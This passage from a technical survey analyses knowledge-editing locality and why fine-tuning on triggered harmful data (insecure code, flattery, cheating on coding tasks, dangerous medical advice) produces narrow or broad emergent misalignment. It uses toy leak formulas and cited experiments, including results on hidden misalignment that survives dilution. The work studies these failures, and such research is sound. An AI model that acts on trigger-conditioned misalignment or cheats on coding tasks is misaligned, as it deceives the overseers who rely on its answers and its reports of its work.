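| MEND | 65.4 | 40.2 | 53.6 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 2.7 | 99.1 | 4.1 |

ROME edits lowered the neighbor score from 83.0% to 78.9% in GPT-J and from 78.1% to 75.4% in the smaller GPT-2 XL. GPT-J still scored higher after the edit but lost slightly more. This difference could be chance, and which model loses more also varies across the other editing methods.

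With every method, the model that did better on paraphrases also lost more neighbors, although the paraphrase difference for constrained fine-tuning is negligible. The edits may have been stronger in one model, so comparisons of locality across sizes need to report transfer to paraphrases as well. The two models also come from different families.

### Ripple effects and model size

Changing one fact can require changing others, and researchers call these further changes ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark with six tests. The examples below use an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

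| Test | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Yes |
| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | No |
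| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Cohen and colleagues used ROME to edit six models with 345 million to 20 billion parameters and found that the average score across six tests rose with model size. Four of the tests require the model's answers to change after an edit, so the average could rise without any gain in locality.

The separate scores for relation specificity are more informative. For edits to popular subjects, ROME scored 18.5% on GPT-2 XL, 20.6% on LLaMA (7 billion parameters) and 50.8% on GPT-NeoX (20 billion). The researchers counted only questions about other facts on the same subject that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so LLaMA got about four fifths of these wrong afterwards. For randomly chosen facts, the scores were 39.4% for GPT-J, 38.9% for LLaMA and 50.7% for GPT-NeoX. Preservation improved only in the largest model, which differs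 from the others in more than size.

The editing method made a bigger difference. Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. On popular subjects, this gave a relation specificity of 78.0% for LLaMA, 74.4% for GPT-NeoX and 83.8% for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Neither preservation test measures the kind of leakage that width might reduce. Both use questions about the edited subject, whose key is nearly the same whether the question concerns a sibling or a mother, so p is close to 1 at any width. The choice of v\*, not the separation of keys, keeps the answer about Prince's mother unchanged. RippleEdits has no questions that check whether facts about other subjects, such as another musician's siblings, stay the same.

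### Predicting where an edit spreads

A model's gradients also help predict where an edit will spread. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, 2024) took each edit in RippleEdits and computed the gradient of the answer's probability for the edited fact and for a related fact. These gradients show which weights matter for each answer. In GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the cosine between the two gradients correlated with how well the edited model answered the related question, with correlations as high as 0.85.

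That correlation covers only the four tests that require the model's answer to change. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on the two preservation tests, so gradient similarity helps predict where an edit spreads as intended, but not which facts it damages. Both models also erred on a prompt close to the edited one. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, they completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria."

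In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the damage more directly and found that edits to GPT-J changed 65% of the neighboring facts that should have stayed the same, averaged over five editing methods. The rate was higher for facts whose keys were closer to the edited key, most clearly where the facts to be preserved were densely clustered. This fits the leakage formula, although Huang and colleagues describe the pattern as a correlation.

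They also compared methods on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-J with 6 billion and Llama 3 with 8 billion. MEMIT adapts ROME to edit many facts at once, and PMET refines MEMIT. AlphaEdit removes the part of each update that would affect a stored set of other keys. JNO, the paper's own method, plans edits to neighboring facts together and rejects those that look risky. The first three score columns show relation specificity on RippleEdits, and the last three show neighbor scores on CounterFact after 2,000 edits.

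| Method | Same subject: 1.5B | Same subject: 6B | Same subject: 8B | Neighbors: 1.5B | Neighbors: 6B | Neighbors: 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 39.0 | 37.5 | 36.1 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 45.4 |
| MEMIT | 39.7 | 41.6 | 43.5 | 58.2 | 61.9 | 47.4 |
| PMET | 36.3 | 41.3 | 47.1 | 59.1 | 63.9 | 51.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 31.8 | 43.6 | 55.7 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 65.6 |
| JNO | 58.8 | 65.6 | 72.4 | 75.5 | 78.0 | 76.6 |

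The two tests lead to different conclusions about model size. Other facts about the edited subject are preserved better in larger models with every method except ROME. Facts about neighboring subjects are preserved least well in the 8-billion-parameter model with every method except JNO. However, the three models come from different families, and without scores for the unedited models we can't tell how much editing degraded each one.

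The ROME results on neighbors are weak evidence about locality. If the scores compare two probabilities, as in the original benchmark, a model ruined by editing would score about 50%. After 2,000 ROME edits, the models also succeeded on only 53% to 62% of the edited facts, so they barely distinguished edited subjects from neighbors. AlphaEdit damaged the models much less. If failed neighbors count as leaks, its d′ is about 2.6, 3.1 and 2.4 from the smallest model to the largest, with no steady trend.

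### Many successive edits

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues edited six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and measured their general abilities. With ROME, larger models deteriorated more slowly. With MEMIT, the damage didn't depend on size, so the paper's summary that larger models suffer fewer side effects is too broad. General benchmarks are also a poor test of whether edits affect neighboring facts, as were the random facts used in the first tests of ROME. Instruction-tuned models declined more slowly too, and instruction tuning also helped in model merging. After 10,000 successive edits, the models they tested produced only empty or random text.

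At around 7 or 8 billion parameters, the results of editing vary greatly with the method and model family. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier methods lost much of the edited knowledge after 4,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), several earlier editors scored near zero on Mistral-7B after roughly 20,000 edits. The paper's own method still worked after as many as two million edits, though on other benchmarks and models.

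*ALOE* (2026) measured locality by how often a model's output on unrelated prompts stayed exactly the same after up to 1,301 edits. ROME scored at most 0.20 on Qwen3-8B, and AlphaEdit scored between 0.33 and 0.58 on Llama 3. The paper's own method scored at least 0.98 on every model and benchmark, but only 22% to 47% of its edits carried over to paraphrases. It achieved near-perfect locality partly by learning a condition too narrow for most uses.

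Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison within one model family in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. They first tested a change to the training procedure. Earlier studies had trained a model on each fact until it learned it before moving to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues instead cycled repeatedly through all 1,000 facts, the success rate of one LoRA-based method on Llama 3 8B rose from 3.8% to 90.5%.

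When a single matrix was fine-tuned in Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, about 99% of the edits succeeded at every size, and general ability stayed near its original level. But success on paraphrases fell from 83.4% in the 7-billion model to about 78% in the 14-billion, 69% in the 32-billion and 65% to 68% in the 72-billion. With 100,000 edits, the largest model learned 99.8% of the statements but succeeded on only 57.6% of the paraphrases.

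Larger models may have tied the new facts more closely to the training wording, or the edits may have been weaker in those models. Yang and colleagues searched for the best matrix to edit only in the 7-billion-parameter model, and they used the same position or relative depth in the others. Comparing the models on neighboring facts, at equal success on paraphrases, would help separate the two explanations.

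## What decides between a general and a conditional solution

If every training example contains the trigger, a model can fit the data equally well by always showing the behavior, which is a general solution, or by showing it only when the trigger is present, which is a conditional one. Training error is the same for both, so something other than fit to the data determines which one the model learns.

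### A two-feature model

A toy linear model makes the choice easy to calculate. It is only an illustration, since a language model isn't linear and has far more features.

Suppose each input has at most two features. A shared feature of strength b is present in every input and stands for whatever all conversations have in common, such as the assistant's usual persona. A trigger feature of strength a is present only in triggered inputs. Training sets a weight on each feature, u and v, starting from zero. The model's output is then

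with the trigger: bu + av  
without the trigger: bu

If every training example has the trigger and a target of 1, any weights with bu + av = 1 fit perfectly. The purely general solution is u = 1/b and v = 0, and the purely conditional one is u = 0 and v = 1/a. The solution with the smallest weights, meaning the smallest u² + v², lies between them:

u = b/(a² + b²), v = a/(a² + b²)

Without the trigger, the output is therefore

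leak = b²/(a² + b²)

If the trigger and the shared feature are equally strong, the leak is 0.50. If the trigger is three times as strong, the leak is 0.10. Adding untriggered examples with a target of 0 forces bu to zero, which removes the leak regardless of the two strengths.

Assuming the smallest weights is reasonable because gradient descent from zero converges to them in problems like this one, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows. (In fine-tuning, u and v are changes to the weights.) But developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar method that scales each weight's updates separately. According to *Blockwise Adaptivity* (2019), such methods tend toward solutions in which the largest weight is small. In the toy model, this makes u and v equal, so the leak becomes b/(a + b). Equal strengths still give a leak of 0.50, but a trigger three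 times as strong now gives 0.25.

### Relative strength and model size

In the toy model, the leak depends only on the ratio of two strengths, a for the trigger and b for the shared feature that represents the general trait. When the two are equal, the leak is 0.50. It falls to 0.20 if a larger model represents the trigger twice as strongly, rises to 0.80 if the shared feature doubles instead, and stays at 0.50 if both double. Precision therefore rises with size if size strengthens a more than b, and falls if it strengthens b more. Finer sensitivity to context would raise a, and a tendency to draw abstract lessons would raise b, so the toy model alone gives no reason to expect either trend.

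Zhao and colleagues, who ran the goblin experiment, measured something close to the ratio before training, so we don't have to infer the strengths only from the leaks they are meant to explain, which would be circular. They fine-tuned 120 copies, one for each combination of 15 system prompts, four behaviors (goblins, short reasoning, flattery and cheating on coding tasks) and two models. For each prompt, they averaged the original model's activations over 10,000 web texts and calculated the distance from its average with no system prompt. They then compared this distance with narrowness, which is how strongly the behavior appears under the training prompt minus its average strength under other prompts. More distant prompts tended to produce narrower behavior, with a mean correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

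They also changed the distance directly by training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt, which cut that prompt's distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Behaviors the model then learned under that prompt spread more widely. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 for flattery and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

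Activation patching roughly locates the two features. In models with narrow behavior, restoring the original activations removed more of the behavior when done at the system prompt. In models with broad behavior, it removed more when done at the tokens that open the assistant's answer, which are the same in every conversation. Since the two models come from different families, the study doesn't show how the ratio changes with model size. Testing this would take little compute, because measuring the distances requires no fine-tuning.

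### Comparison with experiments

The toy model's output is a push toward a behavior, not a rate. To get rates, we can let the push shift a bell curve toward a threshold, as in signal detection theory. If z₀ is the model's position before training, p is the push with the trigger and s is the leak from the formula above, then

z(hit rate) = z₀ + p  
z(leak rate) = z₀ + sp

In the toy model, a moderately strong trigger is enough to explain how Saxena contained misalignment without any harmless training data. Suppose the original model sits three standard deviations below the threshold, and the push raises the triggered rate to the 22.8% that Saxena found for Qwen in medicine. With equal strengths, 3.1% of untriggered answers would be misaligned, which is hard to reconcile with the observed zero in 400. With a trigger three times as strong, the rate would be 0.3%, and a count of zero would not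 be surprising. The model also implies that harmless examples should help most where containment is weak. Saxena's plotted results for finance fit this prediction, while in medicine there was almost no untriggered misalignment left to remove.

When the data include untriggered examples, the toy model predicts the hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found after mixing. Ordinary conversations remove the shared feature's contribution, and the trigger's weight grows to make up for it. The proportion of these conversations doesn't affect the final solution, which is consistent with how little dilution reduced GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding prompt.

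When every example contains the trigger, gradient descent from zero raises u and v in constant proportion, so s stays the same from the first update to the last. The behavior can still appear to broaden late in training. With z₀ at −3 and s at 0.3, a push of 4.5 gives a hit rate of 93% and a leak rate of 5%. If further training doubles the push, the hit rate has almost no room to rise, while the leak rate reaches 38%. A tester would conclude that the model had solved the task first and generalized later, although the balance between the features never changed. This may be part of what Schreiber and Goldstein saw in DeepSeek-V3.1, with the coding task as the trigger.

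The two equations also predict a straight line between the two rates once both are on the z scale:

z(leak rate) = (1 − s)z₀ + s × z(hit rate)

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found such lines. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, then tested them on that subject and on others. They varied the learning rate, training length, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), adapter rank and amount of data. For each of 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted to all five models' results explained about 90% or more of the variation.

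The slope of the line corresponds to s. When five models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope was between 0.39 and 0.66 in four of them and 0.16 in the fifth, OLMo-3-7B. In the toy model, a slope of 0.39 corresponds to a trigger 1.25 times as strong as the shared feature, and a slope of 0.66 to one 0.72 times as strong. For flattery the slope was close to 1, so the training subject hardly acted as a trigger.

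This is some of the more useful evidence about size. The models, which ranged from 7 to 14 billion parameters, differed more in how much of the behavior they learned than in how far it spread at a given level of learning. But that range is only twofold, and four of the five models are 7B or 8B. The line was also less reliable for predicting a model left out of the calculation, with a median R² of 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe answers. The study had no planted triggers, so it could not test near misses.

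The lines also complicate the use of d′, which assumes that a stronger tendency to misbehave raises both z values equally. When the slope is below 1, d′ rises as a model learns the behavior more strongly. With a slope of 0.5, for example, raising the hit rate from 50% to 90% adds 0.64 to d′. Two model sizes on the same line could therefore differ in d′ only because one had learned the behavior more strongly.

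### Where the toy model fails

The leak formula describes a finished solution, and extending it with simple training steps doesn't always give realistic results. If half the examples are untriggered and the two features are equally strong, gradient descent raises the leak to about 0.27, when the triggered output is about 0.73, and then lowers it to zero. The broad behavior would therefore appear early and then fade, which is the reverse of what Schreiber and Goldstein observed, though their data had no untriggered examples. The toy model also can't explain why truthfulness declined almost immediately in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and much later in another.

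It also has no layers, although the slope can depend on which layers are trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for advice on do-it-yourself projects was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. One OLMo slope with early-layer training was 1.15, but s cannot exceed 1.

Contrasting examples may also work less well in real networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) showed that even linear networks learn features common to most of the data faster and still give them more weight after training, if the examples vary enough. In that case, the proportion of untriggered examples would matter even at the end of training.

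Nonlinearity can also bias a network toward features that are easier to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on data in which one feature was more reliable and another was easier to extract. Linear networks weighted the two nearly optimally, but networks with one nonlinear hidden layer could rely too heavily on the easier one, and extra layers strengthened this bias. If language models behave similarly, greater depth would amplify whichever feature is already stronger, whether that is the trigger or the general trait. But these networks were tiny classifiers, so it is very uncertain whether the result applies to language models.

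The toy model's most serious limitation for measuring precision is that its trigger is either present or absent, whereas real inputs can partly match a trigger. A fishing trip, for example, is neither a fish recipe nor an ordinary topic, and Saxena's reworded instructions produced about half as much misalignment as the original ones. The model could give such inputs a partial trigger strength, but it can't predict what that strength should be.

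### Inference about the author

The toy model doesn't explain why training on insecure code strengthens malice instead of, say, a habit of writing code. One published answer is that training data are evidence about who wrote them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes the version by Marks and colleagues, who argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects one of them as the assistant. Fine-tuning then shifts the model toward the character that best explains the new data.

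Bayes' rule shows why a few examples could be enough:

new odds of a malicious author = old odds × (probability of the data if malicious / probability if well-meaning)

If the odds that an author is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious author is twice as likely as a benign one to write each example, ten independent examples bring the odds to about even. When the user asks for insecure code for a class, either author is almost equally likely to write it, so the odds barely move. Training can have a similar effect without the language model calculating these odds explicitly.

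Nadaf tested this idea by comparing the first weight update on insecure code with the first update on the same code presented as teaching material. The insecure version pushed harder toward misaligned answers on 69% of 75 questions, as the inference explanation predicts. But most of the initial push has little to do with intent. The difference between the two versions was only about 7% of the push they shared, and an update on harmless chat pushed harder than the one on insecure code (a cosine of 0.0233 compared with 0.0192), which neither the inference explanation nor common sense would suggest.

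If models infer the character of whoever wrote their training data, a fixed amount of harmful data should also do more damage when it covers several subjects, because an author who is harmful everywhere is more likely to be malicious. In Nadaf's experiments, joint training on four subjects raised the log-probability of misaligned answers somewhat more than merging the four separate adapters did. The difference reversed, to −9.2 nats, when changes in the aligned answers were included. Joint training did not reliably make judged answers more misaligned than training on a single subject did.

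### Spillover between overlapping features

The other explanation is that breadth is a side effect of how networks store features. If training strengthens features that overlap with those for harmful behavior, it strengthens the harmful ones too. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attribute emergent misalignment to this kind of overlap. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi's team compared the training data with a harmful direction inside the model and found a shared geometry that pushes answers toward harm.

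The toy model is a simple case of spillover, because its leak, b²/(a² + b²), is the share of a triggered input that overlaps with an untriggered one. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in models with 32 billion parameters. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly both sets of activations shifted during fine-tuning. At a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in that similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions, but at the final layer it explained only 26%. Shifts in activations don't always change a model's answers.

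Schreiber and Goldstein's results also suggest that behaviors closely related to a task change as a model learns it. As models learned to write insecure code, their truthfulness scores correlated with task progress (mean 0.62), while their broader alignment scores hardly did (0.07).

Spillover seems to explain containment better than inference does. An instruction to answer between two tags doesn't excuse dangerous medical advice, so Saxena's data should have been strong evidence of a malicious author with or without the tags. The models could have inferred an author who is malicious only when using tags, but that is an odd character to start from. The educational code is the best evidence for inference, but the request that excused the code could also have served as a trigger, as GPT-4.1's answers in the classroom setting suggest.

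The explanations are compatible. Nadaf's interventions indicate that a general persona existed before the harmful training, and spillover could be how training reaches it.

### What each explanation predicts for larger models

If the overlap is accidental, spillover should decrease as models get wider. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* measured the overlap between the output vectors of different tokens in four open model families with up to about 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. The same paper estimates that parameter count grows as width to the power of 2.52, so a model with ten times as many parameters is about 2.5 times as wide. Its squared overlaps would be about 40% as large, and its typical overlaps about 63% as large. Above 70 billion parameters, developers have mostly added depth, so this benefit should shrink.

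If accidental spillover were the only cause, leaks should therefore fall modestly up to about 70 billion parameters and change little after that. Schreiber and Goldstein found the most misalignment above 200 billion. Their trend is uncertain, but it doesn't support the idea that accidental overlap is the main cause. Spillover could still be responsible if harmful medical advice and harmful general advice overlap because they are related in meaning, since making a model wider needn't separate related features.

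If models infer what kind of author produced their training data, larger models should need fewer and subtler clues to identify a malicious one. Broad misalignment should then increase with model size when the data contain no innocent explanation for the behavior. Larger models should also be better at recognizing an author who misbehaves only under a certain condition, provided the data include contrasting examples.

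An experiment could test whether accidental spillover or inference causes the leakage by training several sizes of one model family on harmful data with no contrasting examples. One version of the data would use a meaningless string as the trigger, and the other would use a good reason for the behavior, with both triggers about equally distant from ordinary prompts. If spillover is the cause, both versions should leak less in wider models. If inference is the cause, larger models should leak more with the string and less with the reason.

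### What a size comparison must hold fixed

Differences in training can easily look like an effect of size. At least six variables need attention.

| Variable | What it can change | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting examples | Whether the data favor a conditional solution | Use the same untriggered and near-trigger examples at every size |
| Trigger salience | How much of the learning attaches to the trigger | Use the same wording and measure its distance from ordinary prompts at each size |
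| Training loss | How strongly each model has learned the behavior | Compare models at equal loss, and also at equal hit rates |
| Number of updates | Whether the model trains on after mastering the task | Test checkpoints throughout training |
| Learning rate | How far each update moves the model | Try several rates at every size |
| Adapter rank | How freely the weights can change | Try both a fixed rank and one that grows with width |

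Across the learning schedules that Zhang and colleagues tried, training loss alone explained about 71% of the variation in alignment on 320 harmful questions. A larger model may therefore look less precise only because it reaches a lower loss in the same number of updates.

These variables can't all be equal at once. With the same number of updates and the same learning rate, models of different sizes will usually reach different losses, and stopping them at equal loss makes the number of updates unequal. Larger models may be more precise because they represent the trigger more strongly internally. If so, forcing trigger salience to be equal would remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure, so it is better to keep the wording fixed and report the salience.

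Researchers could avoid some of these conflicts by using the lines that Mukherjee and colleagues found. Learning rate and training length mostly moved models along a line, and in Qwen2.5-14B, changing the adapter rank or weight decay altered the slope by at most 0.13. Researchers could therefore train models of each size with many settings, plot leaks against hits on the z scale, and compare whole lines instead of single models. They would need to train the same relative range of layers at every size, because the choice of layers changed the slope more than rank or weight decay did. They would also need separate lines for near-trigger and ordinary inputs, because a larger model could improve on one and not the other.
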